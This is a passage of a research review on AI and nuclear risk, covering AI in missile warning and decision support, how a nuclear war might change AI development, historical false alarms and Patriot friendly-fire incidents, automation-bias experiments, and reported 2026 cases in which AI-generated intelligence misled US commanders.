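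Software could also compare satellite and radar data faster than people can, but this helps only if the two sources stay independent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two separate algorithms, trained on different data, as it already requires two kinds of sensor. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (2025), Higgins favours several algorithms and wants the warning system to keep working if the AI fails. Two models could still make the same mistake if their designers shared a wrong idea of what an attack looks like.

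Some errors would get past any amount of cross-checking within the data. In November 1979, a training tape got into a live American warning computer and set off a false alarm. A realistic tape imitates all the sensor readings of a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI that combined those readings would almost certainly have classified them as a real attack. To recognize the error, someone had to look at evidence outside the data.

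Depp and Scharre also suggest an easier measure, which is to change how programs word their reports. If a program detects that crews are fuelling a missile, it should report "fueling" and not "preparing to launch". An analyst who reads "fueling" is more likely to look for further evidence, while "preparing to launch" contains a conclusion that the program has no basis for.

### More time for the leader

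AI could save time long before a launch. At the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis, at least 36 hours passed between an American spy plane photographing Soviet forces and senior officials hearing about it. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that software that shortened this delay might have been useful. This gain is the most believable because militaries already use machine learning to sort satellite images.

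Time is much scarcer after a launch. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that forces need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order once they receive it. If faster communications cut that from 15 minutes to 5, the president could wait ten minutes longer and still fire in time. But forces could also carry out a hasty order ten minutes sooner, leaving less time to discover a mistake. The change helps only if leaders use the time to wait. Horowitz thinks extra minutes could let them reason more slowly and deliberately, and Higgins argues that governments should use AI to create time rather than rush decisions. Nobody has shown publicly that leaders who get an earlier warning would wait longer.

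AI could also relieve the pressure by making a state surer that it can retaliate. It could plan decoys and movements that hide mobile missiles. After an attack on military satellites, it could route warnings and orders through commercial or allied ones. But these measures would have to work under attack, and each outside network would give an intruder another way in.

### Checking agreements and defending networks

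AI could help states check that others are keeping their arms agreements. Software can compare satellite images taken over months and flag new construction or unusual vehicle movements. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* proposes AI judges that both sides trust, which could make otherwise impossible agreements workable. Such a judge might examine secret records and reveal only whether a country had kept its promise. This is only an idea for now, and both governments would have to believe that neither had tampered with the judge.

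The simpler kind of monitoring carries a risk, because software that can count a rival's mobile launchers for a treaty can also help to target them. It would also do little to verify limits on AI. Lin points out that satellites can detect silos and submarines under construction, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without reading the code running on it, which a government could easily disguise.

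Scharre and Depp say AI is already being used to defend command networks. McDonnell and colleagues describe software that looks for weaknesses, helps to repair them, and detects when a user or machine behaves oddly. Such software would reduce the risk of war if defenders could find and fix weaknesses before attackers used them, and if the software, which needs wide access, did not itself become a target. The public evidence so far is mostly about attack. The UK AI Security Institute's test of two OpenAI models, for instance, involved no active defenders, so it did not measure how well AI can protect a network.

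According to Lin, AI is less risky where little depends on any one result, people have time to review it, success is easy to judge, and users can isolate a failure. It also helps if companies already use AI for the same purpose. Network defence meets several of these conditions, and predicting which missile parts will soon wear out meets them easily. Missile warning does badly on most of them, although it is where a more accurate answer could do the most good.

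Rehearsing crises with AI in peacetime at least leaves time for review. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes running a language model through a crisis hundreds of times to see which choices tend to lead to escalation. Keay reports that human exercises led to similar conclusions, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because Keay used findings from war games to set up the model.

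### Too much trust and too little

Horowitz suggests that AI could be dangerous at one time and protective at another. People tend to trust a new technology more than it deserves. After some accidents they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. Trust comes to match performance as people gain experience with the technology.

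Protective software can fail in either of the earlier periods. Operators will accept a false alarm if they trust the software too much, and may ignore its correct finding that an alarm is false if they trust it too little. Horowitz thinks that overconfidence is the greater danger and that a little excess suspicion might be useful in missile warning.

Horowitz also expects states to take more risks when they are less confident in their ability to launch a second strike. The United States can move slowly and carefully. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate, because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons in a first strike. If he is right, we can't conclude much about the countries most likely to use AI badly from reassuring evidence about the Pentagon.

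### Where the views part

Hardly anyone on either side expects a government to give an AI system the routine power to start a nuclear war. The two sides disagree about how much protection that provides. Singer says leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Shaw and colleagues worry about how leaders form that judgement. The Arms Control Association likewise warns, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that AI may distort the information people use and the choices they consider. Lin describes an extreme case in which software does everything from reading the sensors to making a confident recommendation, and the person who decides has no other information.

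People who hope to make AI protective mostly accept this danger, but they disagree with the pessimists about how governments will respond to it. Their proposals depend on militaries keeping sensors separate, testing software against both kinds of error, and using any time they gain to wait. The pessimists expect rivalry to push governments towards faster responses and more connected systems.

The views also lead to different priorities. Singer would spend less effort on "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and more on arms races and hypersonic missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for a standard American method of assessing each proposed use, arguing that the benefits will be hard to obtain without one.

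## The views on what a nuclear war would do to AI risk

Few people have written about what a nuclear war would do to AI, and hardly anyone has studied it. The literature consists mostly of forum posts, passages in books and essays about other risks, and lists of proposed research questions. Most of the writers are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds a lot of AI safety research. *CERI SRF 22 nuclear risk stream*, an introduction for summer researchers, estimated that about 12 people in the existential-risk community were working full-time on nuclear risk in 2022, around two-thirds of them at ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe.

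Michael Aird (2022), in *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, suggests that nuclear conflict might "trigger riskier development and deployment of bioweapons or AI", but adds that he has not thought about what would follow. He drafted the post in about three hours and then moved to AI governance. Much of the debate is similarly preliminary, so its arguments deserve more attention than its numerical estimates.

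### Three different wars

People who disagree about the effect on AI are often picturing different wars.

A limited exchange leaves the governments and industry of the leading AI countries mostly intact, but it can still be large. Turchin's *The Dangerous Future of the Nuclear War* quotes a study in which India and Pakistan fire 250 weapons at each other's cities. In that scenario, between 50 and 125 million people die, smoke cools the planet by 2 to 5°C, and recovery takes more than ten years.

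In a great-power war, nuclear weapons hit several of the leading AI countries. Hundreds of millions of people may die, and some of the main centres of research and chip-making are destroyed, but other industrial countries continue to function.

In a collapse of industrial society, no surviving country can maintain electricity grids, long-distance trade and advanced manufacturing. Nuclear blasts alone would be unlikely to cause such a collapse. Vasco Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* cites an estimate that the largest possible first strike, by Russia, could destroy an area equal to 3.4 per cent of the world's urban land. A more likely cause is famine during a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. Stephen Clare's *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022) estimates a perhaps 5 per cent chance that a large exchange would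 cause a severe nuclear winter. That figure is uncertain, since the two estimates of smoke per kiloton that Grilo uses differ almost seventyfold.

### A delay that leaves time to learn

The most hopeful view is that a nuclear war would delay advanced AI for decades, giving people longer to learn how to build it safely. A forum user called Greenless Mirror offers a version of this view in *What are the surviving worlds like?*, a discussion of how humanity might get through the arrival of powerful AI. Greenless Mirror does not recommend a war, but speculates that one, or something like it, could set back progress without wiping people out, and that the survivors could use the delay to come up with something better.

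The argument depends on three premises. The first is that a war would destroy the chips, power and expert teams that advanced AI depends on. The second is that knowledge of how to make AI safe would keep growing during the resulting delay. The third is that whoever finally built advanced AI would be at least as careful as today's developers. If all three hold, a war would lower the risk from AI.

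The premise about destruction is safe to assume for a collapse, plausible for a great-power war and doubtful for a limited exchange, and the length of any delay depends mostly on the chip fabs. The premise about safety knowledge is weaker than it looks, because safety researchers use the same chips and live in the same cities as everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI is ten years away and a thousand people work on safety. They will do 10,000 person-years of work before it arrives. If a war delays AI by forty years but leaves only a hundred of those researchers, they will do 5,000 person-years of work in the fifty years available, and the world will be less prepared despite the much longer wait. Some safety work also requires experiments on advanced models, which would no longer be available after the war.

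Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) lists extra time for reflection among the possible benefits of a catastrophe, but suggests this benefit is probably small. Richer societies can afford to have more people think about distant dangers, it argues, and growth tends to make groups less hostile to each other. The essay reaches no conclusion about the net effect.

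A long pause in scientific progress would also leave time for other things to go wrong. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, points out that science depends on tacit knowledge, which teachers pass to students in a fairly small number of places. A catastrophe that hit mainly those places might stall progress for decades. In that time, a second catastrophe could occur, perhaps from weapons people already knew how to make, or an authoritarian regime could emerge and use surviving technology to make itself permanent.

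### A worse world to build AI in

The opposing view is that AI developed after a nuclear war would be more dangerous than AI developed without one, even if it came later. The main argument for this is clearest in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. War tends to speed up technology through public spending, make governments accept risks to be first, and leave hostility that makes cooperation difficult. Governments would want to be first to develop AGI, so a war makes a careless race to it more likely.

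The essay judges futures mainly by how much suffering they contain, but its argument about AI races works just as well for anyone who wants humanity to survive. The essay assumes that governments would control AGI projects. Companies lead the field now, but a nuclear war might well change that.

Aird wonders whether strikes on cities with many effective altruism organisations would be especially harmful, since losing those organisations might raise existential risk. The field is small and concentrated in a few cities, so it is easy to lose. Military demand for autonomous weapons after an exchange might also raise the risk, as might political change. Macias (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, expects the survivors of a full exchange to live under military aristocracies or regimes like North Korea's, next to regions of anarchy that their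 neighbours are waiting to invade. Grilo quotes the philosopher William MacAskill as saying that the biggest long-term effect of a nuclear war may well be on whether a democracy or a dictatorship develops AGI.

*Odds of recovering values after collapse?* sets out both sides of the dispute over whether values would get worse. Pessimists think we have been unusually lucky, since most societies in history had much worse values than ours, so values would probably turn out worse a second time. Optimists reply that survivors would remember most of what people believe now and could build on it, rather than starting from the morals of 1000 BC. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* disagrees with Beckstead and MacAskill on this point. It considers democracy quite likely in a civilisation that recovered, but mainly argues that nobody should be confident either way.

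These mechanisms would not all follow from the same kind of war. A race to AGI needs rival states with working industries, which means a limited exchange or a great-power war that leaves at least one power largely intact. Military aristocracy and anarchy would follow a collapse, and a government that cannot feed its cities will not be training large models. Adding both dangers together at full strength would therefore overstate the risk from any one war.

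A shock could also make people more cooperative. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes a 1954 experiment in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp made peace once they had to solve a shared problem, and notes that governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War. But it concludes that wars usually lead to more wars. Aird's *Appendix* (2022), part of a research agenda on nuclear risk that Aird and Will Aldred worked on, says that a small nuclear exchange might harm cooperation on AI, but that it might also be right to take a neutral view of its long-term effect. It includes a suggestion from the researcher Luisa Rodriguez that somebody write out one concrete scenario, step by step. People tend to assume that survivors would obviously cooperate or obviously fight, and to work through a scenario they would have to explain why.

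### How large a risk factor

The best-known account of existential risk factors is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about one in six, with a one in ten chance from AI and only one in a thousand from nuclear war as a direct cause. According to Clare, he also guessed that a tenth of the total risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, came from great-power war. Most of that must come from indirect effects, such as riskier AI.

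Clare reaches a similar figure, 1 to 2 per cent before 2100, by splitting the danger into causal chains. More than 99 per cent of this estimate comes from future weapons. Clare puts the chance that militaries deploy some transformative new weapon at 5 to 30 per cent if the great powers stay at peace and 30 to 70 per cent if they fight. At the midpoints, war makes deployment about three times as likely. Clare estimates that such weapons, once deployed, would have a 0.1 to 15 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in peace and a 0.5 to 25 per cent chance in war. Clare puts the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship after a war at about 1 in 10,000, far lower than Macias's picture would suggest.

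Those numbers are not specific to AI, because AI is one of several possible weapons in the model and Clare does not separate its share. He left out the effect of tension on cooperation, which is central to the argument about races, because he was too unsure of its size. He sees some benefits of tension, since tense governments also invest in defences. Clare reports that several academics "kind of hated" the model, and he expects some of its probabilities to change by a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a wider range, 0.05 to 2 per cent over the next century, for existential catastrophes caused directly by war.

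Grilo distrusts the whole approach. He puts the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, and complains of a "regression to the inscrutable". By this he means that writers first argue that famine after a nuclear war might kill everyone, then, when that looks unlikely, turn to effects that nobody understands, such as what post-war values would do to AI. The criticism is fair, and it is a good reason to ask how such effects would come about. But an effect can be both poorly understood and large, and Grilo grants that this is a crucial question. He has a stronger, practical argument that someone who worries about the values built into AI can probably do more by working on AI than by trying to prevent a war that might influence those values.

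### Countries that escape the war

Some forum writers argue that a nuclear war would slow AI little and might speed it up. They expect that many developed countries would escape even a nuclear war between superpowers and could continue AI research. After seeing the destruction elsewhere, those countries would want any technology that promised protection. An attacker who wanted to stop AI would have to target it directly, as in the preventive strike on research centres, internet infrastructure and chip fabs that Turchin calls an "anti-AI nuclear war".

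Governments have room to spend more. In a comment in Aird's appendix, the researcher Carl Shulman notes that the United States spends about a thirtieth of its national income on its military, compared with a tenth at the height of the Cold War. A frightened country could therefore triple its military budget without exceeding that precedent. Turchin adds that a state strong in both AI and nuclear weapons would have much more power than a state with only one, which gives governments a motive to spend more.

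Countries that wanted AI after a nuclear war might still be unable to build it, because most of those likeliest to escape a great-power war don't make advanced chips. A much smaller event could also disrupt trade. In a passage that Aird's appendix quotes, the interviewer Robert Wiblin imagines that after a single radioactive "dirty bomb", countries might refuse each other's shipping containers for fear of what was inside. That would quickly hurt chip-making. Frightened governments might also spend money on interceptors and shelters, which would not bring AGI closer. The argument that nuclear war would speed up AI development is strongest for a limited exchange far from Taiwan.

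### AI as the way out of nuclear danger

Macias argues that nuclear danger is a reason to want advanced AI sooner. On this argument, a nuclear war will happen eventually as long as the yearly risk stays above zero, and human institutions make too many mistakes to lower that risk permanently. Macias cites the slide back towards autocracy and confrontation since the mid-2010s as evidence. In Macias's view, a superhuman AI could propose better political solutions than people can and would have no nation or faction of its own to favour, so speeding up AI is "the only prudent strategy".

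Jackson Wagner, replying on the same forum, agreed that the nuclear risk was serious but disputed the conclusion. At Wagner's rough figure of 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over thirty years is about 14 per cent. Wagner thought the danger from AI over the same period might well be larger, and that AI seemed more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone. Wagner would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk, about 5 percentage points at that rate, in exchange for a decade of safety research.

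Macias answered that a war that left survivors could still ruin the future. He imagined a civilisation that has a major nuclear war every 150 years and needs 1,000 years to recover from each, so that it spends nearly nine-tenths of its time recovering. Turchin describes a similar cycle and thinks that after a few rounds it would amount to extinction. If they are right, preventing nuclear war matters a great deal, but it doesn't follow that speeding up AI development is a good way to do it.

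The weakest premise is that advanced AI would make nuclear war less likely. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, as far as an outsider can tell, powerful AI is as likely to multiply the yearly risk of nuclear war by ten as to divide it by ten. Starting from Wagner's 0.5 per cent, the risk would become either 0.05 or 5 per cent. The average is about 2.5 per cent, five times the present risk. Macias describes a world in which a trustworthy AI already helps to govern, but reaching it means passing through the years when rivals most fear each other's progress.

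### The atomic precedent

The closest historical case is the Second World War's effect on atomic research. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium atoms can split. Six and a half years later the United States tested an atomic bomb. The US government's first grant for the work was $6,000. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, the Manhattan Project eventually needed more than 130,000 people and about $26 billion in 2013 money.

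World War II did not speed up every country's nuclear research. Soviet physicists dropped most of theirs when Germany invaded in 1941 and resumed it on a small scale in 1943. The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to matter. The United States, whose factories no enemy could reach, raced ahead. This roughly fits the view that countries spared by a nuclear war would speed up their work on AI.

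The Soviet Union also developed a bomb soon after being devastated. It lost around 27 million people in the Second World War and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. It knew that a bomb was possible, and its spies had stolen the plans. Published papers and copies of trained models could similarly help the survivors of a nuclear war develop AI. But the Soviet Union could mine uranium and build reactors for itself, while no country today makes advanced chips entirely on its own.

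Nuclear research became secret during the race to build the bomb and stayed secret after the war. By 1940 American physicists had agreed to withhold their fission results. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped and warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. In 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project.

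The Manhattan Project's record on caution is mixed. When Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues calculated that it would not, but they worked in secret, so no outsider could check. The project began for fear of a German bomb, yet when it became clear that Germany had none, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. The project continued after its original justification had disappeared, which supports the worry about militarised AI.

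International control failed soon afterwards. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place, and no country could veto the penalties. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to take the larger initial risk. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and did not want inspectors in his closed country. Historians still disagree about whether he would have accepted any offer. The two countries had just won a war as allies and still could not agree, which is a discouraging precedent for states that had just fought a nuclear war against each other.

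American work on nuclear weapons slowed after the Second World War. Many scientists went home in 1945, and in 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs. It built up its arsenal quickly after the first Soviet nuclear test and the outbreak of the Korean War. Cooperation followed the near miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Less than a year later, in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. So a limited nuclear exchange could plausibly push governments towards agreement or towards a race, depending on whether they were more afraid of the weapons or of each other.

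The Center on Long-Term Risk essay extends the pattern to other countries, linking India's nuclear programme to its conflict with China, Pakistan's to the 1971 war with India, and Israel's to its wars with its neighbours. This list includes only states that built or tried to build a bomb. Japan and West Germany came out of a disastrous war and did not build one, partly because the victors disarmed them and the United States then protected them.

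The analogy works best for a limited nuclear exchange, after which rich and frightened governments would still have their laboratories. Even then it is imperfect. The Second World War started the race to build an atomic bomb, which no company was building for profit in 1939. Companies are already racing to build advanced AI, so a war has less room to speed up development, and it could destroy work already under way. An atomic bomb was also dangerous mainly to the other side, whereas an AI that escaped control would threaten the country that built it. If rivals believe in that danger, they have a shared interest in caution that the negotiators of 1946 lacked.

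The analogy is much weaker for a great-power war, since the bombs would fall on the countries that lead in AI. A collapse has no modern precedent. Beckstead notes that the worst disasters since rapid scientific progress began have each killed less than about 5 per cent of the world's population. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it came before that progress began. Beckstead asked historians whether industrial technology was bound to appear. David Christian thought that its most general features were, but Joel Mokyr thought that without Europe's unusual scientific culture no other country would ever have built digital computers. If Mokyr is right, a collapse that destroyed that culture could delay advanced AI indefinitely.

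## Whether people check what machines tell them

The value of keeping a human in the loop depends on what that person does when the machine is wrong. Officers who usually accept what they see on a screen add little protection, but if they usually look for other evidence before believing it, better software should mostly help.

### Four nuclear false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado and at other American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from the training tape that Lin discusses. Officers convened a threat assessment conference. Missile crews went on higher alert, about ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Meanwhile, staff contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about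 six minutes.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, displays at different command centres did not match, and the sensors had picked up nothing. The fault came back three days later. Engineers traced it to a computer chip worth less than a dollar. The equipment constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles was zero, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

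One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, an aide telephoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 220 missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. June 1980 fits this story better than November 1979, the date usually given, because the November alarm began mid-morning in Washington.

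In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker that received data from new warning satellites. The system reported one American missile and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov judged the warning false because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service. Ground radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but in later interviews Petrov said that he telephoned them and reported a malfunction.

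People caught all four errors using information that the faulty system did not supply. The Americans could check other sensors. Petrov had only his idea of what a real attack would look like, and he later said he had been far from certain. In 1980, the reported attack also grew and shrank at random, which suggested a fault because a real attack would not do that. Software that combined the sensor data into one smooth picture with a confidence score might remove such clues, even if it made fewer mistakes overall.

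### What good outcomes can prove

If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be few historians left to study it, so the well-documented nuclear cases are bound to be ones that people caught. There are also very few of them. Even if each of the four alarms had had a 50 per cent chance of ending in a launch, there would have been a one in sixteen chance that none of them did. Nobody believes the danger was that high, but we cannot rule it out from the outcomes alone.

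The details are more informative than the count because they show that trained officers can reject a false warning reported with high confidence, even under great pressure, and they suggest what helps them do it. American officers had a lot of practice. A Senate inquiry led by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted more than 3,700 low-level conferences about possible missile signals in the eighteen months to June 1980, almost all of them routine. An officer who has seen hundreds of harmless signals will expect the next one to be harmless.

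It is harder to say how much depended on individuals. Petrov thought that colleagues with a purely military education might have reported an attack. But a report would not by itself have launched missiles. Petrov had no authority over any missile, and the Soviet general staff would have had some minutes to see whether the radars confirmed the attack. His decision removed one danger, but there were other checks before a launch, so "the man who saved the world" may be too strong. Nobody knows how well those checks would have worked, which is a reason not to dismiss what he did.

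### The Patriot shootdowns

Errors with conventional weapons leave survivors and lead to official inquiries, so the record includes bad outcomes as well as good ones. The clearest cases involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system. Its software classifies objects on radar and recommends which to shoot down, or fires on its own if the crew has set it to.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery did not receive the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to respond. They also lacked full communications with their headquarters, which might have had better information. The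 British inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system.

Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but had not decided to fire. Although a person was present at every stage, the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

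In between, an American F-16 pilot who had very little time to decide also believed a machine. Cockpit instruments warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and the pilot fired on a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt.

The crews had reason to fire quickly. Iraq was launching ballistic missiles, and a crew that waited for more evidence might have died. The Patriots engaged nine of these missiles with apparent success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, so friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that a largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit those conditions.

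The Patriot crews had less time and fewer independent sources than the officers in Colorado in 1979, and they had good reason to expect an attack. A nuclear alert during a war would be more like their situation than like the peacetime alert of 1979. But a president's decision to launch would still involve more people, and a president would presumably hesitate far longer over a nuclear launch than a lieutenant does over one interceptor.

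People can also make mistakes by relying too little on a machine that is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew, under the strain of a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them.

### Experiments on automation bias

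In experiments, unlike in historical cases, researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it, from commission errors, in which they follow the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simplified flight simulator and told them that its gauges were always accurate. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that the gauges showed but the aid did not report, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65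 per cent of the time.

Professionals did not do much better. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 experienced airline pilots in a simulator, and the pilots missed about half of the automation failures. In one scenario, a false message reported an engine fire while the other instruments stayed normal, and the pilots who faced it shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing a second sign of fire that had not been there. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference, but those who already felt personally responsible for checking the automation made fewer errors. The sample is small, and shutting down one engine of several is a cautious choice, while launching a nuclear weapon is not.

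Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments with 558 people, participants saw a rapid series of images, decided which targets were enemies and which were civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to 50 per cent. The participants were ordinary people who had good reason to doubt themselves because they had seen each image for less than a second, whereas a missile-warning officer can go back and look at the data.

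The largest study set in a national-security context is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and looked at who changed their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern is more encouraging about specialists than about a president or minister who has used a chatbot at home. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

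Other experiments have found too little trust. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) had nearly 275 students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students tended to rely on themselves even when the aid was better. They had expected a machine to be perfect, and seeing it make an obvious mistake seems to have made them distrust it. Automation bias therefore depends on how the machine has performed so far and on how easy its mistakes are to see, so a rate measured in a cockpit can't be assumed to hold in a command centre.

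People may miss a larger share of a warning system's errors when it makes very few. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found a similar effect when they asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. More accurate software can still reduce the total number of uncaught errors. If it made one-fiftieth as many errors and people missed four times the share of them, the number uncaught would fall by 92 per cent.

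Chatbots may be harder to check than gauges. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton in which users of language models spent less and less time examining the answers, and relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong. Researchers have tested few serving officers and have published no such test of missile-warning crews. The experiments show that the bias is real and often large, including among professionals, but they do not measure how often a trained crew would accept a false nuclear warning.

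### The Chinese ship

The first prominent case of a language model reportedly bringing nuclear powers close to a clash became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

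An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write up the result in the military's usual report format. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship.

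Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story, including how many sources supported each detail. Four people familiar with the episode described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other source, said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the mistake, but in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report and officials found the mistake.

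The strongest claims come from a single source, who called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so readers have to take the sources' word that the cargo was harmless. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, Schuler reports, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three senators have since demanded investigations into reported military AI failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Four sources agree on the outline, so something close to this likely happened, though they may have heard it from the same colleagues.

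Whether it almost started a war is a matter of judgement. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port, with China's agreement, and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding without consent during a war would have been more dangerous, but still several steps from a nuclear exchange.

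The *Yinhe* incident also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis-simulation programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without questioning where the data came from. But AI, Schneider said, makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

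Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, better than it fits the commanders, who apparently did not know that they were relying on a chatbot. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work in a familiar format. A warning about automation bias would not have helped them much, but a label on the report disclosing the use of a chatbot might have. A year earlier, Shanahan had asked that assessments supporting nuclear decisions include this kind of disclosure.

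The final check did work. Someone went back to the underlying intelligence before anybody boarded the ship, and had time to because a cargo ship is slow. It is hard to say how close the case came to failure without knowing whether that check was routine or lucky. According to the Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard method for catching them.

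### Minab and the speed of targeting

The other much-discussed case from the war with Iran is weaker evidence about AI, because old data could have led to the same strike without any AI. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the defence secretary put the reported deaths at at least 175, about 120 of them children. The military was using Maven, a system that brings intelligence together and helps to select targets, but Keating writes that the probable cause was outdated data fed into it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note had been missed and that systems did not share information.

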